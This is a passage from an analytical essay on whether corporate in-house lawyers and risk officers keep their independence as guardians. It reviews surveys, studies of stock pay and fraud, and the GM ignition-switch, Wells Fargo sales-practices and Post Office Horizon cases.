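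The lawyers then read four ethical dilemmas and chose between two lawful responses to each. In one, a general counsel works with senior executives who often make racist remarks. They are his friends, and they have laughed off his mild attempts to stop them. He can either talk to them off the record and suggest that they keep such behaviour strictly private, or send them a formal note warning that he will have to tell the board if nothing changes.

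Lawyers who saw themselves mainly as employees tended to prefer responses like the private talk, while those who saw themselves mainly as lawyers preferred responses like the formal note. Lawyers who spent more time on non-legal work were more likely to identify as employees, as were those who feared that the company would outsource their work.

This is some of the most direct evidence that the partner role may make lawyers less willing to escalate, but the cases were imaginary, and Gunz and Gunz make no claim about cause. Non-legal work may change how lawyers see themselves, or companies may give that work to lawyers who already think like managers. A private talk can be the better choice if it works, although advice to keep racist remarks quiet would mainly protect the company from embarrassment.

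The results are less clear about influence. The researchers report that lawyers who did more non-legal work tended to feel isolated from strategic decisions, which suggests that doing useful business tasks did not get them into the important discussions. But their summary links the employee outlook to more involvement in strategy. These two statements are hard to reconcile, so the survey is better evidence about non-legal work than about strategic influence.

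Gunz and Gunz had also found in earlier research that in-house lawyers report surprisingly little conflict between their profession and their employer. Lawyers who expected to move into senior management reported even less. A lawyer who reports no conflict may have become good at balancing the demands of both, or she may have stopped noticing the conflict, or managers may be keeping awkward questions away from her.

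### How risk and compliance officers win acceptance

Executives often defer to lawyers more readily than to other guardians. An accounting officer at Alphacorp told Nelson and Nielsen that executives tended to back off when a lawyer said there was a legal problem, but would argue with an accountant. Advisers who can't cite a law may have to work harder for influence.

In *How experts gain influence*, Mikes, Hall and Millo compared the risk departments of two British banks, which they call Saxon and Anglo. The two departments had the same influence on paper, but Saxon's took part in critical work throughout the bank, while Anglo's had little visibility outside its own areas of expertise. The researchers attribute the difference to four skills: trailblazing, toolmaking, teamwork and translation. Saxon's risk managers were strong in all four and Anglo's in only some.

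Their academic paper on the two banks, *How do risk managers become influential?* (2014), draws on five years of research and focuses on toolmaking. In-house experts compete for the attention of busy decision makers. Personal connections help, but risk managers can also gain influence by adopting, using and reworking tools.

In the scanner company, such a tool might be a one-page summary of every foreign agent, showing who owns the agency, where it banks and how its fee compares with others. If the chief executive reads the page before each deal, he will see the missing shareholder without the lawyer having to bypass the sales manager. He would also still have the page if the sales manager stopped inviting the lawyer to calls.

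However, the more she reworks a tool to suit managers, the less it may help her as a guardian. They might ask her to shorten the page, for example, and a green or amber rating could then replace the ownership question. The comparison of Saxon and Anglo helps explain why managers paid attention to one risk department, but it doesn't establish that the department stopped more bad loans.

Ethics and compliance officers have a harder time showing that they are useful. *Legitimating the legitimate* (Treviño, den Nieuwenboer and colleagues, 2014), which used interviews with 40 officers, found that companies had mostly hired these officers to answer doubts from outside, but that the officers faced major challenges to their legitimacy inside the company. Part of the problem, Niki den Nieuwenboer says in *Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy, study finds* (Diepenbrock,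 2017), is that nothing happens when an ethics officer does her job very well, which makes it difficult to justify spending money on the work.

Some officers therefore avoided the word "ethics" and talked about integrity or business principles instead. Others reported how many employees they had trained or how many calls the ethics hotline had received. These numbers make the work visible, but they are as hard to interpret as counts of known violations.

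Changing the vocabulary may do little harm if managers then listen to the same warning. It becomes a problem if the officer presents ethics only as good for business, because she will then have fewer arguments against a bribe that looks profitable when the company is unlikely to be caught.

*Growth through ethical identity work* (den Nieuwenboer, Treviño and colleagues, 2024) found that coworkers see ethics and compliance officers as threatening, and that the officers feel threatened in return. The officers have to manage this tension to succeed, and moving them to a separate office would not remove it.

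### Access gained and refusals made

Much of this research measures whether managers consult an adviser or how she sees her job. It gives less information about whether she stopped anything. Almost every lawyer Nelson and Nielsen asked could imagine going over a manager's head to stop a deal, but few could remember doing it.

The lack of refusals could mean that the lawyers had improved plans early, as Heineman claims to have done at General Electric. It could also mean that they had softened their advice, that managers had taken the worst plans to someone else, or that nobody had proposed anything unlawful. An adviser can't always tell which explanation is right, because she may not know about plans that managers kept from her. She may also misjudge her own influence, because general counsel rate their legal departments much more highly than other executives do.

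Suppose the scanner company's lawyer questions the agent's fee in April and the sales team decides to sell without the agent. Her access has changed the deal without her having to refuse anything. Now suppose she instead adds a strict anti-bribery promise to the contract and the agent stays. She has been to the same meetings and again refused nothing, but the company still pays the 9 per cent fee to an agency whose owners it doesn't know.

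A survey that asked how often managers consulted her would produce the same answer in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher would need the sales team's first proposal, the lawyer's comments and the contract the company signed. The researcher could also check for forum shopping by looking for requests that managers moved from one lawyer to another. Many companies already keep much of this in their email and contract files, so an internal auditor could make the comparison for a sample of deals.

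## Whether strategic duties and stock pay weaken monitoring

Few companies would open those files to outsiders, so finance and accounting researchers have mostly worked from public records. Listed American companies disclose who their best-paid executives are, what they earn and when they trade the company's shares. Courts and the SEC publish lawsuits and enforcement actions. By combining these records, researchers can study whether a company gets into less trouble after a lawyer joins its executive team, and whether that depends on how the company pays her.

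Morse, Wang and Wu (2016), in *Executive Lawyers*, studied both strategic duties and stock pay. They found that hiring a lawyer as an executive was associated with a 50 per cent fall in compliance breaches and a 32 per cent fall in monitoring breaches. Lawyers whose wealth depended heavily on the share price prevented fewer monitoring breaches, but no fewer compliance breaches. Heineman's supporters can cite the first result, and Kim's can cite the second.

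### Compliance and monitoring

*Executive Gatekeepers* (Morse, Wang and Wu 2015), an earlier draft of the same study, divides an executive lawyer's work into four duties: keeping the company in line with regulations, watching for misconduct, running the legal department and helping with strategy. The researchers assume that she can't neglect regulation or her own department, so the more time she spends on strategy, the less she has to watch for misconduct.

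The draft measures compliance failures using SEC enforcement releases about a company's accounts and unusually profitable trades by insiders. It measures monitoring failures using securities fraud class actions by shareholders, backdated stock options, and accounts that look manipulated although no authority has acted. None of these measures counts bribery directly, so the hospital scanner case would appear in the data only if it led to something they do count, such as a shareholder lawsuit.

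The two groups overlap. A company that inflates its profits may face both an SEC action and a class action over the same accounts. Morse and colleagues explain the division partly by the lawyer's personal risk, since they think a compliance failure most endangers her reputation and money. But their examples of heavily penalized lawyers include William Sorin, whose case came out of the backdating scandal, which the draft classes as a monitoring failure. Sorin, the former general counsel of Comverse Technology, paid more than $3 million in penalties and can never again serve as an officer or director of a public company.

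### How the comparison works

The 50 and 32 per cent figures come from a difference-in-differences model, which compares the change at companies that hired an executive lawyer with the change at companies that did not. Suppose that 10 per cent of companies in each group had a breach in the years before the hiring, and that afterwards the rate is 6 per cent among companies that hired a lawyer and 9 per cent among the rest. The rate fell by one point even without a lawyer, so the estimated effect of hiring one is a fall of three points rather than four. That is a one-third reduction from the 9 per cent expected without the hiring.

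This method removes any difference between the two groups that stays the same over time. If one group has always been more honest, its honesty affects the figures equally before and after the hiring.

Companies that appoint an executive lawyer may differ from those that don't, so to study pay, Morse and colleagues compared only companies that had hired one. Some had recruited the lawyer from a law firm and others from another corporation. In the draft, they paired companies that hired in the same period, belonged to the same industry and had a similar estimated likelihood of fraud.

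The researchers expected that if stock pay drew lawyers away from monitoring, it would at first affect recruits from corporations more than those from law firms. A lawyer fresh from a law firm has built her whole reputation on legal work, has little experience of creating value in other businesses, and has probably never had pay that rises with a company's share price. The researchers also relied on a 1995 study by the sociologist Jean Wallace, who found that lawyers employed by corporations were less committed to the legal profession than those in law firms.

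The researchers also estimated how much the identity of the general counsel matters. In the draft, differences between individual general counsel explained 4.6 per cent of the variation in companies' governance records, compared with 11 per cent for chief executives. For investment, the figures were 2.8 and 3.9 per cent. The published version estimates that general counsel matter about half as much as chief executives. That is a substantial influence for a legal adviser, though most of the variation comes from other sources.

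### What compensation delta measures

An executive's compensation delta is how much her wealth changes when the company's share price moves by one per cent. A general counsel with $2 million of shares and no options has a delta of $20,000. In the 2015 draft, the standard deviation of delta, which measures how widely delta varies, was $52,851. A lawyer would need about $5.3 million in shares to have a delta that large.

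Stock pay could in principle make an in-house lawyer a better guardian. If investors punish fraud severely, a lawyer with a lot of shares loses money when fraud comes to light, so she has more reason to prevent it. But shares also reward her for growth. If an hour spent protecting a new patent adds more to the share price than an hour spent checking the sales figures, and doesn't hurt her reputation, she has a reason to spend it on the patent.

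The draft contains some evidence of this. An increase of one standard deviation in delta was associated with a 5.7 per cent rise in spending on research and development, which the researchers attribute to lawyers spending more time on the legal risks of innovation. The result was more robust for stock options alone, which reward a large rise in the share price but are worth nothing if the price falls too far.

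### How much of the gain stock pay removes

According to the published abstract, lawyers with high delta prevent "25 percent fewer breaches than are typically mitigated by having an executive gatekeeper". Suppose a group of companies would have 100 monitoring breaches without executive lawyers and 32 fewer with them. The most natural reading is that high delta reduces this gain by a quarter, so the lawyers prevent 24 breaches instead of 32.

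However, according to a sentence that Legal Business quotes from the study, hiring a senior lawyer reduces securities fraud by 31.4 per cent on average, but hiring one with high equity incentives reduces it by only 6.6 per cent. The gap is 24.8 percentage points, so the abstract's "25 percent" seems to mean 25 of the 100 expected breaches rather than a quarter of the 32 that a lawyer would usually prevent.

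| Company's arrangement | Breaches prevented, of 100 expected | Breaches that still happen |
|---|---|---|
| No executive lawyer | 0 | 100 |
| Executive lawyer, average effect | 32 | 68 |
| High delta, if 25 per cent is a share of the gain | 24 | 76 |
| High delta, if it means percentage points | 7 | 93 |

On the first reading, stock pay removes a quarter of the benefit of having an executive lawyer, and on the second it removes almost four-fifths. The second is more likely to be right because it also fits the 2015 draft. In that draft, an increase of one standard deviation in delta was associated with a 22 per cent higher likelihood of a class action. This cancelled 67 per cent of the improvement from hiring the lawyer, or 89.9 per cent in a stricter test that also accounted for the chief executive's stock incentives.

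Other figures changed between versions. Queen's University's *Are Internal Watchdogs More Like Bloodhounds or Poodles?* summarises a draft with another title and gives a 43 per cent reduction in securities fraud from hiring an executive lawyer. The published figure is 32 per cent, for monitoring breaches. Such changes are normal when researchers revise their methods, but they are a reason not to treat any of the percentages as precise.

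On either reading, a company with a high-delta lawyer still has somewhat fewer monitoring breaches than it would with no executive lawyer. The study suggests that a company gets much less monitoring from a lawyer it pays mainly to raise the share price, but not that bringing a lawyer into strategy makes the company worse.

### Inattention or silence

Kim and Langevoort mostly describe a lawyer who sees a warning sign and explains it away, but the lawyer in this study may never see it because she is busy with better-paid work. Morse and colleagues stress that this requires no bad intent. It is still erosion in the sense used here, because the business work itself takes the time she would have spent looking for warning signs.

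It may also explain an apparent conflict with the experiments by Moore and colleagues, in which the type of pay did not significantly affect agents' private valuations. Every agent in those experiments had the relevant facts and had to answer the question, whereas a general counsel decides for herself which questions to look into. Pay could have a large effect on whether she looks for doubtful transactions, even if it has little effect on how she judges those already in front of her.

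The data also fit a less innocent explanation. Suppose a general counsel learns of an accounting problem that would cut the share price by 20 per cent if it came out. With a delta of $52,851, she would lose about $1 million, and she might stay quiet for that reason. The public record would look the same as if she had never noticed the problem, but the failure would be in escalation rather than detection.

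Kim's proposal to limit the stock that companies give their lawyers would help with both. But Bird and Borochin (2016), in *The Role of the Chief Legal Officer in Corporate Governance*, note that shielding a general counsel from influence could undermine the trust that top managers build by working together, which is also Heineman's concern about access. They call the tension between the two roles a "facilitator-monitor paradox" and think more research is needed to find out when it affects governance.

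### Why the companies may differ in other ways

Companies don't appoint executive lawyers at random. A board that has become worried about misconduct might hire one and, in the same year, replace the finance chief and expand internal audit. If breaches then fall, a difference-in-differences estimate of the lawyer's effect would include the whole decline, because the method removes only differences between companies that stay constant over time.

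Timing can also mislead, because a company may promote its general counsel just after an unusually bad run of lawsuits. Some of that run was probably bad luck, so the number of lawsuits would tend to drop the next year whoever held the job. Choosing comparison companies with a similar risk of fraud reduces this problem but may not remove it.

The link between stock pay and weaker monitoring may also reflect a company's ambitions. A company planning to expand quickly may offer its lawyer more stock, recruit someone with business experience and take more risks with its accounts, without the stock causing the weaker monitoring. Morse and colleagues compared companies that recruited from law firms with those that recruited from corporations, before and after the hiring, and found no differences in their tests. They also compared companies whose chief executives had similar stock incentives. These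 checks are useful, but neither measures what the board wanted when it wrote the contract.

Delta can also rise without a change in the contract. If the share price doubles, so does the delta of a lawyer who holds only shares. Share prices that have climbed fast sometimes collapse, and shareholders tend to sue after a collapse. High delta could therefore come before class actions even if lawyers' behaviour never changed. The published study's focus on lawyers who already had high delta when they were hired limits this problem.

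The draft also raises the possibility that some companies never wanted much monitoring and appointed a lawyer as a "totem" of good governance while expecting her to work on strategy. The researchers tested this explanation and rejected it. Even if it were true, shareholders who saw a lawyer among the executives would have less protection than they might assume.

### A veto over insiders' trades

Stock pay did not reduce lawyers' effectiveness on compliance, which the draft measures partly by insider trading. Jagolinzer, Larcker and Taylor (2011) studied insider trading more closely in *Corporate Governance and the Information Content of Insider Trades*, and Bagley and Roellig took their evidence on blackout windows from this study. A 2008 draft of the study drew on the trading policies of 260 American companies, according to Law Department Management Blog's *General counsel make a difference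 in corporate governance, specifically insider trading*.

Companies restricted insiders' trading for an average of 48 days around an announcement, but about 24 per cent of all insider trades took place inside these periods. These trades were more profitable than others, so the restrictions did little by themselves. Requiring the general counsel's approval made the difference. Inside the restricted periods, trades that needed approval earned 0.07 percentage points a day less than trades that did not, after adjusting for risk. That adds up to 12.6 per cent over the 180 days after the trade, compared with 7.2 per cent across all trades.

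Jagolinzer and colleagues also found that insiders' net purchases predicted surprises in later earnings only when the trades were made without approval, which suggests that insiders were using private information in those trades.

The usual objection is that honest companies are more likely to adopt strict rules, so their honesty may explain why their insiders profit less. The evidence against this is better here than in most of this research. Companies that required approval had more private information for insiders to exploit, and the gap in insiders' profits remained when companies were matched on the amount of private information. Insiders at the companies that required approval also hadn't made smaller profits in earlier periods.

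The records cover only trades that took place. A general counsel may have refused the worst requests, or executives may have stopped making requests they expected her to refuse. Either outcome would satisfy a guardian, but in the second case her veto deters requests without requiring much courage from her.

Refusing a trade is also easy for a general counsel. She can see the proposed trade before it happens, the law against insider trading is familiar, and her own name is on the approval. A refusal costs one executive some money or makes him wait, but it costs the company nothing. In the scanner case, the law is harder to apply and a refusal costs the company a $60 million contract. The trading study is therefore weak evidence about how general counsel behave when a refusal costs the company money.

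### Highly paid lawyers and the accounts

Accounting leaves more room for argument. Managers must estimate, for example, how many customers won't pay, and a series of optimistic estimates can raise reported profits without clearly breaking a rule. In *Corporate General Counsel and Financial Reporting Quality*, Hopkins, Maydew and Venkatachalam (2015) asked whether high pay weakens a general counsel's influence over such choices. They counted a general counsel as highly paid if she was among the company's five best-paid officers.

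Companies with a highly paid general counsel had lower-quality financial reporting and more aggressive accounting. The researchers concluded that general counsel seem to stray from their gatekeeping role "to some extent". Auditors appear to respond to the added risk, since *Does the Presence of a General Counsel in Top Management Affect Audit Effort* found that they put more work into auditing companies whose general counsel was in top management.

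The top-five measure in *Corporate general counsel and financial reporting quality* is crude because it combines pay with rank and doesn't separate salary from stock. A general counsel can also drop out of the top five because a colleague received a large bonus, even if her own job hasn't changed. Hopkins and colleagues suggested that stock grants might explain their results but did not formally test this. Morse and colleagues present their study as filling that gap.

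Later research suggests the opposite. Maryland Smith Research (2022) describes a study in which companies with an influential general counsel made more conservative accounting choices and released bad news sooner. The researchers classed a profit forecast as bad news if it was below investors' expectations, and took a larger share-price reaction as a sign that managers had held the news back longer. They think these general counsel were trying to reduce the risk of being sued, which rises when the share price falls suddenly.

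The two findings are hard to reconcile fully. An influential lawyer might insist on warning investors promptly, because staying silent can lead to lawsuits, and still let managers use every favourable estimate the rules allow. That would not explain why one group of researchers found aggressive accounting and the other found conservative accounting, but differences in how they measured influence and accounting quality may explain it.

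### General counsel at companies accused of fraud

*Why Don't General Counsels Stop Corporate Crime?* (Avci and Seyhun, 2016) gives the harshest assessment. It examines how general counsel and other insiders traded their own company's shares at companies that faced class actions over securities fraud. *Can GCs Perform a Compliance Role and Act as Strategic Advisors?* (Friedman, 2016) describes the sample as 131 such cases between 1996 and 2014, each settled for at least $25 million. The average settlement was $170 million.

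The general counsel sold heavily before the alleged fraud came to light and the share price fell, so they avoided losses. In *Why general counsels don't stop corporate crime* (2016), a university summary, Seyhun calls them "part of the fraudulent group".

If he is right, many of these lawyers knew something was wrong, which fits conscious self-interest better than Langevoort's gradual blindness. But some of the pattern arises because the period a class action covers ends when the alleged fraud comes to light, so anyone who sold shares during that period avoided the fall in price, whether or not they knew of the fraud. Executives who receive much of their pay in stock also sell regularly to spread their risk, so unusually heavy selling is more suspicious than profit alone.

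Companies sometimes settle to avoid the cost and uncertainty of a trial, so a settlement doesn't prove guilt. But settlements this large make it less likely that the claims had no merit.

The bigger limitation is that every company in the sample had a major scandal. A company whose general counsel stopped a fraud in its first month would not have been included. Avci and Seyhun's evidence is useful for understanding how some general counsel behave when gatekeeping fails, but it isn't enough to answer the question in their title for companies as a whole, or to show that general counsel with strategic duties fail more often than others.

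### Caught and uncaught misconduct

Lawsuits and enforcement actions record only misconduct that somebody noticed and chose to pursue. The law review article *Corporate Crime and Punishment* points out that the American government does not measure corporate crime rates as it does the rates of most other crimes. The article therefore relies on substitutes, including whistleblower complaints to the SEC and consumer complaints about financial companies. These rose over the decade it studied, though people may also have become more willing to complain.

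This makes a fall in recorded breaches hard to interpret, because executive lawyers could be either preventing breaches or helping to hide them. Suppose 100 companies commit fraud and 30 per cent of them get caught, which produces 30 cases. If the lawyers stop 32 of the frauds, the number of cases falls to about 20. It also falls to 20 if all 100 frauds go ahead and the lawyers help hide them, reducing the chance of discovery from 30 to 20 per cent.

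Morse and colleagues tried to address this problem with a score that uses a company's accounts to estimate how likely it is to be misstating them. On this measure, both the benefit of an executive lawyer and the damage from stock pay look smaller. In the draft that Queen's University summarises, hiring the lawyer reduced uncaught misreporting by 9 per cent, and stock pay cancelled 18 per cent of that reduction. If 100 cases were expected without the lawyer, she would prevent 9 without strong stock incentives and between 7 and 8 with them.

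Some of the apparent effect on class actions may therefore come from a change in how often companies are sued rather than in how often they mislead investors. The score may miss better-hidden manipulation, because its designers based it on the accounts of companies that authorities had caught.

### Studies since 2020

Hsu and Liu (2024), in *Does the presence of a general counsel in top management affect securities class action lawsuits?*, found that American companies with a general counsel in top management were less likely to face a securities class action between 2003 and 2014. When shareholders did sue, these companies' share prices reacted better, courts were more likely to dismiss the case, and the duration and settlement were more favourable to the company. The results held after the researchers controlled for several differences between companies.

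Hsu and Liu conclude that these general counsel are effective monitors, which would explain the pattern if their companies behave better and so face weaker claims. Better legal defence would also explain it, since an experienced lawyer can improve a company's disclosures, keep its records in order and fight a claim well without preventing any misconduct. Shareholders benefit either way, but only preventing misconduct is guardian work.

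Another recent study, by Jagadison Aier, Justin Hopkins and Syrena Shirley, examined a different combination of roles at nearly 1,500 companies from 2003 to 2019. It compared companies whose chief legal officer was also the corporate secretary, the officer who organises the board's meetings and papers, with companies that gave the two jobs to different people. ACC Docket's *How Combining the Roles of Corporate Secretary and Chief Legal Officer Impacts Legal Risk* reports that companies combining the jobs were less likely to face regulatory violations or shareholder lawsuits, and paid smaller penalties when violations occurred.

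Hopkins had earlier found worse accounting where the general counsel was highly paid, so his two studies suggest that the kind of extra duty matters. Serving as corporate secretary gives a general counsel regular contact with directors and lets her see what managers send them. This access should help her detect and escalate problems, and the role gives her no sales target to meet. Rank and strategic work bring her closer to the chief executive, but not necessarily to the board.

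The combined job may also be common at companies that are well run for other reasons. According to survey figures in NACD's *Companies Achieve Better Legal Outcomes When CLO Is Corporate Secretary*, 73 per cent of chief legal officers at large listed American companies hold both roles. The companies that separate the roles may be unusual in ways the researchers did not measure.

### Kim's review of the evidence

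Kim's 2021 chapter reviews these finance and accounting studies and concludes that general counsel are effective but conflicted gatekeepers. She calls the evidence complex and mixed. In her account, general counsel seem willing to police serious illegality but often tolerate aggressive conduct, and several of the results fit that distinction. General counsel limit insider trading when they have a veto, and stock pay doesn't seem to weaken their compliance work. Hopkins and colleagues found that they tolerate aggressive accounting, and Hsu and Liu cite a 2016 study that linked having general counsel in top management to more aggressive tax planning.

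The pattern also roughly matches the prediction from the experiments on bias that judgement erodes more where the rules are unclear. But it would also appear if lawyers simply feared punishment for clear violations and saw little personal risk in grey areas.

Other results fit Kim's distinction less neatly. Hsu and Liu cite 2021 research that found a lower risk of a sudden share-price crash at companies with a general counsel in top management, apparently because managers hid less bad news. But they also cite a 2016 study that linked the same arrangement to higher credit risk, the risk that a company won't repay its debts. *The Association Between Corporate General Counsel and Firm Credit Risk* (2016), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by that study's researchers, explains that bond investors pay close attention to senior managers' integrity and risk tolerance, so conflicts in the general counsel's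 role could matter to them.

Shareholders and bondholders can reasonably judge the same lawyer differently. If she helps the company take a lawful gamble that pays off, the shareholders keep most of the gain, while the bondholders get only what they were owed. Higher credit risk may therefore show that she is a partner in risk-taking without showing that she has failed as a guardian.

The pay study also raises a difficulty for the theory behind Kim's chapter. Kim argues that giving lawyers gatekeeping duties makes sense because of economies of scope, meaning that they can do the extra task with little extra effort as part of their existing work. For example, a lawyer drafting the scanner agent's contract has already read about the agent's fee. But if Morse and colleagues are right, looking into the fee further still takes time, and a lawyer with large stock incentives has more profitable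 uses for that time.

Kim ends by reviewing one study of lawyers who sit on the board of directors, and raises the possibility that appointing them is the best way to promote compliance. Morse and colleagues cite a 2011 study that found better financial reporting at companies with a legal expert on the board. A lawyer-director would not have negotiated the agent's contract, and could question the chief executive as one of the people who can dismiss him. But she would learn about the agent only if someone inside the company told the board.

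## Three corporate failures and what the lawyers and risk officers did

Official investigators can often find out what a company's lawyers knew and whom they told, because they read internal emails and question the people who wrote them. Lawsuits and share trades seldom reveal this. At General Motors, Wells Fargo and Britain's Post Office, investigators found that warnings had reached lawyers or risk officers years before the harm stopped.

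### General Motors' ignition switch

General Motors (GM) began recalling small cars in February 2014 because the ignition key could slip out of the "run" position while the car was being driven. GM's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. The board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken about eleven years. His law firm had worked for GM before, but his May 2014 report criticised the legal department at length, and GM dismissed 15 employees, several of them lawyers.

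These lawyers defended GM against claims by people injured in its cars and by the families of those who died. For each claim, a lawyer asked engineers to explain the crash, estimated what a jury might award and recommended a settlement. Committees of lawyers approved the larger settlements, but the general counsel had to approve only those above $5 million. Each claim concerned one crash, and GM closed the file once it had paid.

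The lawyers nevertheless saw in the claims a pattern of airbags failing to open. In July 2011 the in-house lawyers met engineers and pressed for an investigation. The engineers assigned one investigator, who had still not explained the pattern two years later.

A lawsuit revealed what had misled GM's own investigators. Brooke Melton had died in a Chevrolet Cobalt in 2010, and an expert working for her parents compared switches from different years and found that GM had changed the part without changing its number. In April 2013, the family's lawyer questioned the engineer responsible for the switch about the change. GM settled that September for a reported $5 million, an amount that did not need the general counsel's approval, and began the recall five months later.

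The lawyers were therefore slow to detect the defect, but by 2011 they knew enough to worry. They took the problem to the engineers, who had the expertise to investigate it, but failed to escalate it within their own department when the engineers made little progress. They had little opportunity to refuse, because neither a recall nor the sale of a car required a litigator's approval.

The narrow way GM had divided the work probably explains more of this than the partner role does. Lawyers valued claims, engineers looked for causes, and a separate set of committees decided on recalls. A lawyer who settled a claim at a sensible price had done her job, even if the same switch was still in hundreds of thousands of cars. The lawyers weren't helping a product team launch the Cobalt, and nothing in Valukas's account suggests that they kept quiet to stay welcome at its meetings.

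The engineers had a similar problem. They had classified unexpected stalling as a matter of customer convenience rather than safety, partly because they didn't realise that losing power also disabled the airbags. Everyone who handled the issue later treated it as less urgent because of that label. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, described a habit called the "GM nod", in which everyone in a meeting agrees to a plan that nobody intends to carry out.

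Defending GM against lawsuits may still have biased its lawyers and slowed them down. The experiments on judging after taking a side suggest that this work could make a defect seem less likely than a driver's mistake. But a lawyer who defended lawsuits and never gave business advice would be just as exposed to this bias.

GM's lawyers may have been too far from the business in one respect. A lawyer who worked with the Cobalt's engineers every week might have asked how the airbags got their power, and an engineer who read the claim files might have connected the stalls to the deaths. The general counsel, Michael Millikin, later told the Senate that he would review every proposed settlement involving a death or serious injury. This should bring more warnings to the top of the legal department, but it doesn't help litigators understand how the cars work.

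### Wells Fargo's sales practices

Wells Fargo set its branch employees aggressive targets for selling extra products to existing customers. To meet them, some employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties, and the public learned that it had dismissed about 5,300 employees over sales misconduct in roughly five years.

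The bank's independent directors investigated and reported in April 2017 that the law department had treated the misconduct largely as a series of legal costs. Employment lawyers advised on dismissing the employees the bank caught, and other lawyers estimated the likely fines, damages and refunds. Those amounts looked small for a bank of its size. Customers had paid only about $2.6 million in fees on the accounts that consultants first identified as possibly unauthorised.

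Like GM's litigators, these lawyers handled many small pieces of a large problem, and the money at stake in each piece was a poor measure of how serious the problem was. A customer who loses $25 seldom sues. Thousands of dismissals for the same offence are a sign that something is wrong with the sales targets, but no single employment case required a lawyer to say so. The lawyers had enough information and easy access to senior managers. Their main failure was that they did not recognise the pattern and report it to the directors in terms that conveyed its scale.

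Claudia Russ Anderson, the retail bank's group risk officer, was responsible for looking at the whole business rather than individual cases. She worked inside that business and reported mainly to its head, Carrie Tolstedt, with a weaker reporting line to the bank's chief risk officer. The directors' report described Tolstedt as disliking challenge and bad news, and found that Tolstedt and her close colleagues had minimised the problem when they reported to the board.

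The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, accused Russ Anderson of failing to challenge the sales programme or escalate the misconduct, and of misleading its examiners. If that is right, she had detected the problem but did not escalate it. In January 2025 the OCC ruled against her, banned her from banking and fined her $10 million.

This is the strongest of these cases for the view that closeness to the business compromises a guardian. But it doesn't separate the effect of the partner role from that of Tolstedt's power over Russ Anderson's pay and career, which would give even a risk officer who never helped anyone sell an account a reason to stay silent. The case is better evidence against letting the head of a business control her own guardian than against letting a guardian help that business.

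Greater independence did not prevent the failure either. Wells Fargo's chief auditor, David Julian, worked outside the retail bank and answered to a committee of the board. The OCC fined Julian $7 million on the same day it ruled against Russ Anderson. It also fined Paul McLinko, the audit executive who covered the retail bank, $1.5 million. All three could ask a federal appeals court to review the orders against them. The former chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, had settled for $1.25 million in 2020.

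The former general counsel, James Strother, settled with the OCC for $3.5 million in January 2021. The settlement did not establish that the regulator's allegations were true. Tolstedt accepted a ban and a $17 million penalty, pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination and received three years' probation.

The directors' report also needs some caution, because the directors had an interest in showing that managers had withheld information from them, and Tolstedt declined to be interviewed on her lawyers' advice. The directors did acknowledge some mistakes of their own, such as not centralising the risk function sooner. The OCC's findings against the auditors are a useful check on the report's emphasis, because they suggest that people with direct access to the board also knew enough to say more.

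### The Post Office and its Horizon system

The Post Office, which the British government owns, runs most of its branches through self-employed sub-postmasters. When its accounting system, Horizon, showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office often brought the prosecution itself, using its own lawyers and outside firms. Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied, was faulty. About 1,000 people across the United Kingdom were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025).

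The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, has published only the first volume of its final report. That volume came out in July 2025 and covers the human impact and compensation, but it also finds that a number of senior employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. Findings about individual blame will come in the remaining volumes, which the inquiry has said it will publish together after giving the people it criticises a chance to respond. In July 2026 Williams was "still some months away" from finishing, and the remaining volumes had not come out when police gave the update that Rowe describes in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*.

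Until then, the most useful assessment of the general counsel comes from two governance experts whom the inquiry appointed, Dame Sandra Dawson and Katy Steward. The Post Office Project's *Governance?* (2024) quotes much of their second report. Dawson and Steward compared what people did in three episodes with normal standards of governance, and deliberately avoided judging anyone's motives.

Two of the episodes took place in the summer of 2013, when Susan Crichton was general counsel. The Post Office had hired the forensic accountants Second Sight to review complaints about Horizon, and their interim report was due on 8 July. On 3 July Crichton heard a second, more serious warning. Simon Clarke, a barrister at Cartwright King, the firm that handled the Post Office's prosecutions, had concluded that a key expert witness was compromised. The witness, Fujitsu engineer Gareth Jenkins, had known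 about bugs in Horizon and had not disclosed them to defendants.

Clarke's warning put past convictions at risk as well as future cases, and he also advised the Post Office to review all its criminal cases. Crichton had the central facts before the board met on 16 July, although she received the full written advice about Jenkins only around the time of that meeting.

Crichton had written the board's paper on Second Sight and would normally have presented it, but Alice Perkins, who chaired the board, kept her out of the meeting. The directors spent much of their time on how Crichton had managed Second Sight, and far less on the findings in its report, which was only eight pages long plus appendices. They were worried enough about wrongful prosecutions to ask about insurance for themselves, but they did not ask why lawyers had advised a review of every criminal case.

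Dawson and Steward call the exclusion "unexpected and unusual". It kept out the only person with expert legal knowledge of the matter, and they think the board might have learned of Clarke's advice if she had been there. The chief executive, Paula Vennells, gave the board a reassuring account that did not present Horizon or the prosecutions as a potential problem.

The experts still think Crichton should have made sure that Vennells understood the danger and, if Vennells did not, gone quickly to Perkins. They think she should have done this before the board met and briefed the directors soon afterwards. On 27 July she and the company secretary told the chair of the audit and risk committee part of what Clarke had said, but not all his conclusions. The Post Office had no agreed procedure for a general counsel to escalate a problem in a crisis.

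Crichton had detected the problem and escalated some of it, but the information that reached the directors was too fragmented for them to see that a witness prosecutions relied on could not be trusted. The experts found the same weakness in written reports, which lacked executive summaries and buried the main points in detail. A guardian who sends the board a long paper can later say she informed the directors, even though they may not have understood the problem.

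### Aujard and the decision to keep prosecuting

Crichton left in 2013, and her successor, Chris Aujard, had no past decisions about Horizon to defend. Cartwright King sent him an induction note about Jenkins that described an "important and far-reaching failure" with consequences that were only beginning to emerge. In November, Aujard recommended to the audit and risk committee that the Post Office stop prosecuting people altogether.

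Aujard's recommendation was close to a refusal, but the non-executive directors rejected it, and Vennells sided with them. His paper left out Clarke's advice and repeated positive claims about how few cases the Post Office's review had affected. Aujard may have been thinking of the unreliable witness, but the directors seem to have weighed the cost of prosecutions against their value as a deterrent, and nobody in the discussion told them the strongest reason for accepting his recommendation.

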